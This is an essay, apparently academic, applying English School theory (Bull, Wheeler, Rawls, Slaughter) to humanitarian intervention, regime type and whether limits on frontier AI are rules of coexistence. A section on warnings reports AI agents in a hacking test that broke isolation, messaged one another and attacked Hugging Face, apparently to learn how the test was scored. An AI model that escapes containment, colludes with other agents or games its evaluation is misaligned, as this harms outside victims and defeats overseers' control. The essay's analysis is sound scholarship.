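Vincent, Wheeler and Dunne treated solidarism chiefly as a view about human rights. In *From International to World Society?* (2004), Buzan objected that this ties a general idea to one set of values. He placed pluralism and solidarism on a single scale of how much states share. Near the pluralist end, states share little more than rules of coexistence. Further along, they co-operate on joint projects, such as running a system of world trade. Further still, they converge, adopting similar values and institutions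 at home, as the members of the European Union have done. Keating notes that, for Buzan, the whole debate takes place within a society of states.

States can be solidarist whatever values they share, so two autocracies can be solidarist with each other. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001 and promised to act together against terrorism, separatism and extremism, terms that its members can stretch to cover peaceful opponents. In March 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces into Bahrain to support its monarchy during mass protests. These governments agree about who should rule and help one another stay in power.

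Buzan also distinguished the norms states share from their reasons for keeping them, which may be force, self-interest or belief. On this view, governments with little else in common can still share demanding rules. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every member of the United Nations has agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty restricts trade in them with states outside it. Liberal democracies and one-party states both keep this rule of co-operation, though their political systems remain different. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which commits its parties to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, requires much more agreement about how to govern.

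If solidarists accept Buzan's revision and count the intervention in Bahrain as solidarism, they can no longer welcome solidarism's growth without asking which values have spread. Wheeler uses the term more narrowly, which at least makes clear what he is defending.

### Kosovo, Libya and Syria

Wheeler's *Saving Strangers* argues that a new norm of humanitarian intervention developed in the 1990s, citing the interventions in Iraq, Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo. In Wheeler's account, intervention needed the Security Council's authorisation, and the norm permitted states to intervene but did not oblige them to, as the Rwandan genocide of 1994 had shown. Roberts, who studies the UN's role in war, describes a similar change, in which an institution for the non-use of force became an instrument for using it.

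NATO bombed Yugoslavia in March 1999 without the UN Security Council's authorisation. The bombing appeared illegal, because the UN Charter clearly prohibits force except in self-defence or UN enforcement, as *Just War or Just Peace* (Chesterman, 2000) observes. Britain offered the fullest legal defence, having argued in a Foreign Office paper of October 1998 that states could act without the Council if there was convincing and generally accepted evidence of extreme distress on a large scale, if nothing else would save lives, and if the force was proportionate and limited to that aim. These conditions closely resemble Wheeler's tests.

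Two days after the bombing began, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian draft resolution demanding a halt. Solidarists can cite the vote, but Wheeler warns against reading too much into it. Five of the twelve were NATO members, and most of the others gave the bombing little or no legal support. NATO could have sought approval from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Britain said only the Council could authorise the action, but Wheeler thinks NATO governments doubted they could win the necessary two-thirds. This counts against any claim that they acted on a settled consensus.

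Council members did agree on the standard. In 1998 they had passed three resolutions condemning Yugoslavia's human rights violations in Kosovo, and Wheeler reports that none of them disputed that the violations were happening. Russia's ambassador objected that states must fight such violations "with clean hands" and within the law. A pluralist in Bull's original sense could accept everything the Council agreed on, because its members had not agreed on who would enforce the standard.

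Jackson thought that NATO had recklessly endangered relations between the great powers by fighting over Kosovo. Wheeler replied that Jackson exaggerated how fragile international order was, because the West was so much stronger than Russia that it could intervene without risking a wider war. That was probably true in 1999, but a rule that is safe only while one group of states is dominant is a poor guide for rivals of similar strength.

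After Kosovo, an international commission that Canada had set up tried to put the principle in terms more governments could accept. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, described sovereignty as a duty to protect a population and listed six criteria for using force: right authority, just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects. At the UN World Summit in 2005, governments accepted by consensus that each of them must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. But they left out the commission's criteria and promised only to consider collective action through the Security Council, case by case.

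Solidarists can reasonably see the 2005 text as their greatest success, since every government, including China's, agreed that such crimes are the concern of other states. Pluralists can answer that governments agreed because the text kept the veto and would not have authorised the Kosovo war.

The Council put the principle into practice in Libya in March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. Ten members voted to authorise "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained. NATO went on bombing until the rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, whom they killed in October. Russia and China complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to change a government. Herţa (2013), in *Jus in Bello and the Solidarist Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, is sympathetic to the theory but argues that controversial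 military action in its name has undermined the case for it.

Solidarists reply that the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, that no Council member voted against the mandate, and that civilians might never have been safe while Gaddafi held power. These are fair points about Libya, but they do less to reassure a government that abstained on the understanding that NATO would protect a city and then watched NATO help topple a regime.

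In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. Russia's ambassador referred to Libya when explaining his vote. The UN human rights office later estimated that the war in Syria killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years. The Council never authorised force to protect them. Pluralists think Syria confirms that states without a common political morality will not enforce a moral standard together, and that one abuse of a mandate can make the next agreement harder.

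In February 2012 the General Assembly condemned the Syrian government's human rights violations by 137 votes to 12, and solidarists can cite that vote as evidence of a shared standard. Many of the governments in the majority were not democracies. Some were Syria's regional rivals, which makes their votes weaker evidence, but rivalry can hardly explain the whole majority.

Russia and the United States did agree on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons in September 2013, a month after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the UN Security Council endorsed it unanimously. Inspectors then oversaw the destruction of the stock that Syria had declared. The agreement did not end chemical attacks in Syria, and it came only after the United States had threatened to bomb. But the two governments made it while they disagreed about who should rule Syria and were helping different sides in the war. A ban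 on a weapon required much less of them than a joint effort to protect Syrians from their government would have.

### A danger to everyone

Humanitarian intervention concerns people whose own government harms or fails them, but a government can also endanger people far outside its territory. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with radioactive fallout. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. The United States later paid Japan two million dollars. Even if the Japanese government had agreed to the test in advance, the crew would still have had a complaint, because the fallout harmed them without their consent. So consent between governments does not settle everything a government owes the people it puts at risk.

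Solidarists can apply the same reasoning to frontier AI. A developer that lost control of a powerful system, or released one that helped someone make a new disease, could endanger people in every country. If each of those people has a right to life, the governments that allow the work owe them an explanation and some protection, whether or not other governments have objected. A limit that two great powers designed to protect only themselves would not meet this duty, even if both fully complied with it.

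A government can put its own citizens first and still accept the argument for limits on AI, because reducing a danger that threatens everybody protects citizens and foreigners at the same time. One objection to the solidarist case is that governments owe their first duty to their own citizens. Wheeler (2006), in *Humanitarian intervention*, records the view that armed rescue violates the compact between a state and its citizens, who bear the burden of saving foreigners. Linklater, an English School writer, reports growing pressure on the belief that the interests of fellow nationals must outweigh obligations to the rest of humanity.

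A better pluralist objection is that nobody has been chosen to speak for humanity. Bull pointed out in *The Anarchical Society* that the people who claim to do so have usually appointed themselves, and that no political process has tested their views. States therefore have to do the negotiating. Solidarists can accept this, since the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew received compensation largely because the Japanese government pressed the United States for it. They would add that a government negotiating over a danger to everyone should have to justify the remaining risk to the people who will bear it, including those whom no government represents well.

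This duty rests on Vincent's floor and does not require a liberal political morality, so a one-party state that claims to rule for its people's welfare has as much reason to accept it as a democracy does. The first of Shue's duties is to avoid causing the harm, which a government can do without intervening abroad, by controlling the developers on its own territory.

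## Whether regime type should affect a state's standing

Every government that hosts dangerous developers has the same duty to control them, but some writers think governments should not all have the same rights. A state's standing is the set of rights other states recognise it as having, such as the right to run its own affairs and to have a say in common rules. Under the UN Charter, standing hardly depends on regime type. The philosopher John Rawls thought a state had to meet a minimum level of decency to qualify for standing, and some liberal lawyers would give liberal states rights that others lack.

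### Law that ignores the regime

Article 2(1) of the Charter bases the UN on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and Article 2(7) keeps the organisation out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Article 4 opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. It does not require states to hold elections, and in 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that members could not add their own conditions when voting on an applicant.

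Governments have not always ignored regime type. In December 1946 the General Assembly recommended keeping Franco's Spain out of the UN's agencies, on the ground that he had come to power with help from Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy. Spain joined the UN in 1955 with Franco still in charge. The Charter makes a large exception to the equality of states by giving some of them a veto, but they received it because of their power rather than their type of regime, and Stalin's Soviet Union was among them.

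The best-known statement of pluralism, the view that regime type should not affect a state's standing, is in an agreement on trade with Tibet that India and China signed in April 1954. India was a new democracy and China a new one-party state. The agreement's Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence were respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. No Tibetan signed the agreement, though it regulated trade and pilgrimage in Tibet, and this is the kind of arrangement critics of pluralism object to.

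India and China fought a war over their border in 1962. Singh writes in *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China* that relations then stayed frozen for about two decades. The difference between their regimes was not the main cause of the war. The two countries had promised to respect each other's territory without agreeing where the border ran. A limit on AI that consisted only of general principles could fail in the same way.

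The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) extended the idea to all states, calling for friendly relations "irrespective of their political, economic and social systems" and giving every state an inalienable right to choose its own system. The rule therefore protects states from ideological allies as well as rivals. The Soviet Union supported the text two years after sending tanks into Prague to stop a communist government from reforming itself.

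The declaration does contain one test of how a state is governed. The UN General Assembly protected the territorial integrity of states "conducting themselves in compliance with" the principle of self-determination, and described such a state as having a government that represents the whole people without distinction of race, creed or colour. White-minority rule in southern Africa was the obvious target. From 1974 until 1994 the Assembly kept South Africa's delegation out of its sessions. States with very different political values can therefore agree to lower another state's standing because of how it governs, although they have agreed in few cases besides apartheid.

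### Rawls on decent peoples

Rawls asked in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) which societies a liberal people should treat as equals. He wrote of "peoples" rather than states because he rejected the traditional claim of states that they may go to war for reasons of state and treat their own populations as they like. In his view, a nonliberal people still qualifies as an equal if it is "decent".

A decent people has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through trade and diplomacy. Its law secures a short list of human rights: life, including the means of subsistence; freedom from slavery and forced labour; enough liberty of conscience for people to practise their religion; personal property; and equal treatment of similar cases. Judges and officials must sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. The government must also consult its people through bodies that represent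 the groups they belong to, and officials must give a reasoned reply when someone objects to a policy.

The list does not include competitive elections. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets people of other religions practise without fear and encourages them to take part in public life.

Rawls had two main reasons for treating Kazanistan as an equal. He imagined representatives of liberal peoples choosing principles for relations between peoples without knowing how large or powerful their own was. He argued that they would choose familiar ones, such as independence, keeping treaties, non-intervention and respect for human rights, and that representatives of decent peoples in the same position would choose the same ones. He also thought that refusing decent peoples respect would leave them bitter and less likely to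 reform.

Fernando Tesón and other critics object that the representatives in Rawls's procedure represent whole peoples rather than individuals. In Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent people, nobody represents the citizen whose religion bars her from high office. The objection is strong against Rawls's claim that a decent people deserves full equality, but weaker against his advice not to coerce such a people, because a pluralist would give the same advice for other reasons.

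Rawls calls a state an outlaw if it treats its own interests as a good enough reason for war, or violates the human rights on his list. Liberal and decent peoples do not have to tolerate such a state. They may condemn it, refuse it economic help and, in grave cases, intervene by force. He also thought they should keep some nuclear weapons as long as outlaw states exist.

Rawls's standard is stricter than the pluralist one. A government that kept all its treaties and stayed within its borders for fifty years would satisfy a pluralist, but Rawls would still call it an outlaw if it enslaved a minority at home.

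Whether China would pass Rawls's test is debatable. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. If it does, China fails on human rights, however much its officials consult the public. Democracies can also fall short of the test's standards, and Rawls criticised the United States for helping to overturn elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Failing the test does not rule out a bargain, since a liberal people may still exchange restraints with an outlaw state for safety, though Rawls would have called the result a modus vivendi.

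### Giving liberal states priority

In 1992 Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, argued that law works differently among liberal states, which she defined by legal equality, constitutional rights, representative government and a market economy based on private property. This claim about how states behave was her starting point, and Schleicher follows it through Slaughter's articles of the 1990s in *Liberal International Law Theory and the United Nations Mission in Kosovo*.

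Slaughter's evidence came from the act of state doctrine, under which American courts decline to judge what a foreign government does on its own territory. In the leading case, decided in 1964, the US Supreme Court refused to question Cuba's seizure of a sugar company's property. She thought the doctrine tacitly separated a zone of law, among liberal states, from a zone of politics, where other states belonged.

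In 1995 she imagined a world made up only of liberal states, in which courts and regulators would deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Two years later she argued that such contacts could also include non-democratic states and strengthen institutions inside them. Schleicher calls this a dramatic step away from her earlier work and finds little support for it there. Her later version is still the more useful one for AI, because under it an American regulator could work with a Chinese one.

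None of this takes rights away from any state. In *A Duty to Prevent* (2004), Feinstein and Slaughter went further and proposed that states act together to stop rulers "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They complained that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats North Korea as if it were Norway. Their duty would shift the burden of proof from the governments that suspect a breach to the government under suspicion, so that others could act before anyone had proved one.

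They denied that they were dividing democracies from non-democracies. They looked at internal checks because opponents and critics can expose what an open society is doing, whereas outsiders may learn of a closed society's plans too late. In *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter wrote more bluntly that the Security Council must stop "non-democratic regimes" from acquiring such weapons. Gareth Evans had co-chaired the commission on the responsibility to protect, which the proposal took as its model. He liked the proposal's stress on prevention and collective action, but wrote in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2004) that he had approached it wanting "to find no bones to pick".

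Feinstein and Slaughter applied the duty they proposed to Kim Jong Il's North Korea "but not to Hu Jintao's (or even Mao's) China", because a duty has to be limited to cases where acting on it does some good. This limit is sensible, but it gives up much of the principle. Few rulers have had fewer internal checks than Mao, so his China must be exempt because of its strength. A similar duty for frontier AI would exempt China, the one-party state that matters most.

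Gerry Simpson, another international lawyer, called this way of thinking liberal anti-pluralism, meaning a willingness to override some states' sovereignty for liberal ends. He contrasted it with Charter liberalism, which defers to each state's domestic choices. *Outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) opens its account of the shift towards anti-pluralism with NATO's fiftieth-anniversary summit in April 1999, a month into the bombing of Yugoslavia. Tony Blair said there that democracy, the rule of law and human rights made NATO "more than a military alliance".

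In *The End of the End of History*, Simpson (2016) thinks his earlier contrast was too neat. The Charter protects domestic jurisdiction but gives the Security Council several ways around it, and liberal anti-pluralists tend to defend sovereignty in some places and attack it in others. He mainly criticises the Princeton Project, which Slaughter ran with the political scientist John Ikenberry. In 2006 it proposed a Concert of Democracies that could authorise force without the Council's approval.

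In *Democracies must work in concert*, Ikenberry and Slaughter responded to the fear that a concert of democracies would amplify American power. They argued that if the United States had proposed invading Iraq there, opposition from friendly democracies would have carried more weight with the American public. They may be right, but the United States did invade in 2003 despite loud opposition from France and Germany.

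Simpson also reports an alternative from the lawyer Isobel Roele, who would single out governments for being incorrigible rather than illiberal. On this reading, the interventions in Serbia, Iraq and Libya had less to do with how those countries were governed than with their repeated disregard for Security Council resolutions. Roele thinks Russia and China would accept action on this basis more readily. Her standard suits an AI agreement better than a test of regime type, because a government that loses standing by breaking a limit can recover it by complying, without changing its constitution.

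Ikenberry has since led a project with more modest aims. Its Princeton Principles call for "a minimal set of shared principles", as quoted by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA). Princeton University's *A PIIRS’ Research Community Seeks Universal Principles to Stabilize World Order* dates them to a 2023 meeting. Slaughter still wants an order based on liberal values, but she does not think every order has to be. The UnPopulist's *Are There Better Foreign Policy Alternatives to Liberal Internationalism?* reproduces a conversation in which she says that a great-power agreement on rules like those of 1815 would count as an international order, but not a liberal one.

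### The standard of civilisation

European lawyers ranked states long before Slaughter did. *International Society* (Kaczmarska 2017) sets out the conventional history, in which European states had by the nineteenth century come to see themselves as a club of civilised states bound by international law. *The Standard of Civilization* (Anderson) finds an older source in Grotius, who held that kings could punish "grievous violations of the Law of Nature or Nations" even when those violations had not harmed them.

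To gain full recognition from European states, a government outside Europe had to show that it could protect foreigners' lives, property and trade through courts and legal codes that Europeans respected. In 1883 the Scottish lawyer James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage parts and reserved full recognition for the first. Europeans in a country that had not qualified answered to their own consuls instead of the local courts. Britain obtained this privilege in China in 1843 and kept it until 1943.

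Japan met the standard and gained legal rights by doing so, but it was still not accepted as an equal. It adopted Western-style legal codes and a constitution, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts there. In 1919 Japan asked for a clause on racial equality in the League of Nations Covenant. A majority voted in favour, but Woodrow Wilson, who was in the chair, ruled that a majority was not enough.

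Phil Chan, whom Simpson cites, sees the same pattern in liberal intervention today. The comparison is partly unfair, because the modern tests concern how a government treats people and do not mention race, and many countries outside Europe pass them. But it is fair in that existing members still assess the applicants without being assessed themselves. The states that found China uncivilised also recognised King Leopold's rule over the Congo, where his agents took hostages and burned villages to make people gather rubber. Chinese officials know this history well, and it is likely to affect how they read any AI agreement that gives democracies a higher class of membership.

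### Whether democracies keep their commitments better

The case for giving liberal states priority would be stronger if democracies were more reliable at keeping agreements. There are good reasons to expect them to be, because voters can punish a leader who breaks a public promise, and legislatures and courts make it harder to change course. But elections also bring in leaders who never wanted the agreement.

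Much of the evidence comes from military alliances, because a war shows whether allies keep their promises. Kurt Gaubatz (1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others. Alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy, which are the closer parallel to an agreement between the United States and China, had no such advantage.

An alliance can last for decades without being tested, so other researchers looked at wars. Alan Sabrosky's early estimate was that allies honoured their commitments only about 27 per cent of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell (2000) checked what each treaty required, which was often less than fighting, and their figure was about 75 per cent. The choice of measure changed the estimate by nearly fifty percentage points, which could easily obscure a difference between regimes.

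Leeds (2003) studied wars between 1816 and 1944 and concluded that democracies were less likely than other states to violate an alliance. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid, and attributed this to power changing hands between coalitions with different aims. Leeds also found that major powers broke their commitments more often than smaller states, which is at least as relevant as regime type to an agreement between the world's two strongest states.

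Non-democracies also differ from one another. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that a leader can face punishment without elections if senior colleagues can remove him, as Khrushchev's did in 1964. She studied military disputes after 1945 and measured whether the target of a threat responded with force. Threats from single-party states were about as credible as those from democracies, while threats from personal dictatorships were less credible. A credible threat is not the same as a reliable promise, but both depend on a leader who can be punished for going back on his word.

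Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, found that "bosses", civilian dictators whom the party elite cannot restrain, are more likely than democracies to sign treaties and less likely to comply with them. Other kinds of autocracy differ from democracies slightly or not at all in these respects. Governments of every kind are also more likely to sign a treaty with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with it.

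Studies of conflict suggest the same thing. In *Credible Autocracies*, Perry (2021) found that pairs of party-dominated regimes clash about as rarely as pairs of democracies. In *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation*, Mazumder (2017) found that autocracies start fewer military disputes as they become more central to the network of trade agreements, though peaceful governments may also sign more of these agreements.

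Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) argued that some autocracies cooperate more than others because of differences in how far their leaders answer to others, how easily those leaders can change policy and how much outsiders can see. Cottiero and Haggard (2021) cite their study for the point that authoritarian governments act collectively. They add that such governments can use regional organisations to hold back democracy, which means that reliable cooperation between governments is not always good for the people they rule.

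States choose which agreements to join, which complicates all these comparisons. A landlocked country can comply perfectly with a ban on whaling, but that is no evidence of whether it would keep a promise that required a sacrifice. Jana von Stein (2005) found this problem when she re-examined compliance with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting everyday foreign payments. Governments that had accepted the rule complied much better than those that had not, but she attributed much of the gap to the kind of government that accepted it.

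The same problem affects the finding closest to arms control. Scott Sagan's 2011 review of research on nuclear proliferation reported that democracies are less likely to cheat on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They may be choosier about what they sign, more worried about looking hypocritical, or more exposed to whistleblowers, and nobody has established which. If they are choosier, their good record does not show that they would keep a limit they found painful. Chyzh partly addresses this by modelling signing and compliance together, but the answer then depends on whether the model correctly describes why governments sign.

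### What this means for a democracy and a one-party state

These studies give a democracy little reason to refuse an agreement with another state just because it has one-party rule, but more reason to ask who could remove that state's leader. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. If China still works as a party regime, it should be about as reliable as a democracy on most of these measures. If it has become a personal regime, Chyzh's discouraging finding about bosses applies.

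Averages over many countries are a weak guide to two particular ones, and most of these studies concern alliances, trade or military disputes, not limits that rivals accept on something they both want. The Soviet Union, a party regime, joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after its treaty deadline, but it was open about the delay. Both governments failed to keep their promises, but the Soviet failure was much more dangerous because it was hidden.

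A government can allow for that danger without ranking regimes by asking for stronger assurances from a partner whose conduct is harder to see, and by holding itself to the same terms. The Concert of Democracies could still write limits for its own members. But China would have no reason to sign terms that let democracies build systems forbidden to everyone else, and without China, a limit on frontier AI would miss one of the two countries where most of the work is done.

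## Whether a limit on frontier AI is a rule of coexistence

An AI limit that covers both the United States and China must give a democracy and a one-party state each a reason to keep it. On Bull's scheme, a rule of coexistence would do so. Bull died in 1985, and little English School writing deals with AI. Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Society*, find that few studies connect AI to the main theories of international relations. Of Martin Wight's three traditions of thought, they use realism to explain rivalry over AI, rationalism to explain shared rules and revolutionism to explain appeals to universal ethics. These traditions are ways of seeing world politics, so they do not distinguish rules that rivals can keep from rules they cannot. No English School writer appears to have applied Bull's rules of coexistence to limits on AI. This section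 does so below, using four tests that follow from his scheme, though he never set them out.

### Four tests

The need test is whether states could go on living side by side without the rule. A rule passes if its absence would put one of Bull's three goals (safety, kept promises and stable possession) in serious doubt. The easiest way to apply the test is to imagine a breach. Breaking a rule of co-operation deprives other states of a benefit, while breaking a rule of coexistence leaves them worse off than if they had never dealt with the state that broke it. For example, Japan would lose a service if France stopped delivering Japanese letters, but it would lose ships and sailors if France mined a Japanese harbour.

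A rule passes the harm test if it governs what a state does to other states, or what it lets others do to them from its territory. Bull's rules of coexistence require states to stay out of one another's internal affairs, so these rules cannot regulate those affairs for their own sake.

A rule passes the reciprocity test if each side accepts the restraint it demands of the other. A rule can fail this test and still last. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years, although it lets five states keep weapons that its other members renounce. But neither the United States nor China is likely to accept an agreement that restricts it more than the other.

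A rule passes the regime test if a government could comply fully without changing how it rules. Some rules pass the harm test but fail this one. For example, a treaty requiring every state to hold elections, on the ground that democracies seldom fight one another, would aim to prevent harm to other states, but a one-party state could not comply and remain one.

A proposal that fails these tests may still be a good idea, and states may still agree to it, as they did with protecting the ozone layer. But its supporters need another reason to expect rivals to comply with it.

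| Proposal | Need | Harm to others | Reciprocity | Regime | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning other states of AI incidents | Yes, if they could mistake the incident for an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coexistence |
| Human command of major military operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coexistence |
| Preventing one's AI systems from damaging another state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coexistence |
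| A ceiling or halt on development | Only if the parties believe that uncontrolled development threatens them all | On the same condition | Equal limits, unequal costs | Mostly | Coexistence or co-operation, depending on belief |
| Joint safety research with shared benefits | No | Indirectly | Possible | Yes | Co-operation |
| Rights-based regulation | No | Mostly concerns a state's own people | Possible | No | Shared moral standard |

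### Warnings and human command

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the break-in happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

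If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have had good evidence for a week of a large attack from American computers, and no way to know that nobody in the United States had ordered it. A duty to warn would reduce the risk that a government retaliates against an accident, so it passes the need test. It also does not concern how either state is governed. In September 2026, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents.

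States have accepted a similar duty before. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell other governments, which found out two days later because a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By September the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention that requires states to give notice of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it. An AI version would be harder to write. Reactor operators know when a reactor has exploded, but OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents. A duty to warn is of little use if a government's companies do not know what their systems are doing.

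Human command of major military operations is even more closely connected to Bull's scheme, in which only states have the right to wage war. States would lose some of their control over war if a machine could start a battle that no government had chosen. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Americans benefited from his judgement as much as Russians did, and would have whatever kind of government he served.

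However, the rule's wording could make it worthless. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is in command only in name, and a government that believes the faster side wins may be tempted to cut that time to two seconds.

### The duty not to let harm cross a border

The third proposal already has a basis in international law. Early in the twentieth century, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, began drifting into Washington State, where it damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence is clear and convincing. Lawyers call the general principle the no-harm rule. Canada was responsible for the damage across the border even though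 a private company owned the smelter.

Canada and the United States were friendly democracies, so Trail Smelter alone does not show that the rule can work between different regimes. The *Corfu Channel* case is better evidence. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania should have warned the ships. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it reasoned that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, since Albania kept a close watch on the channel. The judges held communist Albania to the same rule they would have applied to Britain, that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others.

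The court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. So a state that suffers harm can demand compensation, but the no-harm rule does not entitle it to enter its neighbour's territory to look for proof. Albania did not settle the compensation until the 1990s, which shows how weakly international law enforces the rule against a government that will not pay.

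Rivals have already extended the principle to computers. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory to commit wrongful acts with information technology.

How the rule applies to the incidents of 2026 is less clear. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so the break-in was chiefly a matter for American law. AI agents also entered an Australian government portal that year. The victim in that case was a state, but to bring a complaint like the one over Trail, Australia would have to show that the agents operated from another state's territory and did serious damage. Governments disagree on whether merely entering a foreign government's computer is unlawful. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he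 could find no specific rule against it beyond the ban on intervention, while the French defence ministry claimed in 2019 that penetrating French systems can violate France's sovereignty.

The word "knowingly" is the other difficulty. Before July 2026, a government could fairly have said it had no idea that agents in a test might attack a stranger's computers. That is harder to claim now. The rule requires reasonable care rather than perfect safety, and reasonable care probably now includes making developers isolate such tests, monitor them and report escapes. One government might require this by licence and another by party directive, so neither would have to change its form of government to comply.

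### Rules that states could do without

An agreement to do joint safety research is a rule of co-operation. The United States, Russia and China are among more than thirty countries building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. If the project collapsed, they would lose money and knowledge, but none of them would be in more danger from the others. The same is true of a shared laboratory for making AI safer, unless one country's safety methods were the only thing preventing an accident that would harm its neighbours. In that case, the neighbours would need those methods, but they would still not need to run a laboratory together or share the profits.

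Rights-based regulation differs more sharply from a rule of coexistence. Iskandar and colleagues compare three examples. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, are not binding, while the European Union's AI Act is law and carries penalties. All 193 UNESCO members, including China, adopted the recommendation in 2021. This shows that one-party states will accept the language of human dignity when no one can enforce it.

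The AI Act forbids most police use of live facial recognition in public places. A government that relies on such surveillance to find its opponents could not obey that rule without changing how it governs. The rule also mostly protects the government's own people. Solidarists can reply that this is the reason for having the rule, and democracies can certainly keep such rules among themselves. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing that included such rules would need a shared political morality, which the two governments lack.

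### A ceiling on development

The Trail tribunal awarded damages and also limited how much sulphur the smelter could emit, with limits that varied with the season and the weather. The no-harm rule can therefore lead to a ceiling once somebody has proved harm. Supporters of a ceiling on AI want governments to accept one before the harm occurs, because they think nobody would be left to bring a case afterwards.

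*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their treaty would halt progress towards it worldwide, starting with an agreement between the United States and China.

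The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban training a new system with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing system could use at most 10²³. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for its V3 model, three times the upper limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above that limit. They call the limits best guesses and would have preferred to restrict what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

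A second set of limits, on hardware, would require any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. A hobbyist could therefore break the monitoring rule but would find it hard to reach the prohibited level.

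The restrictions on research are the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them. The parties would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose systems, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research for particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The restrictions are included because a ceiling on computation alone would last only a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval.

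The halt would have no fixed end. The suggested conditions for lifting it are a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under worldwide monitoring. The last condition is a rule of co-operation, so rivals that had at first agreed only to refrain from something would eventually have to build something together, which is harder.

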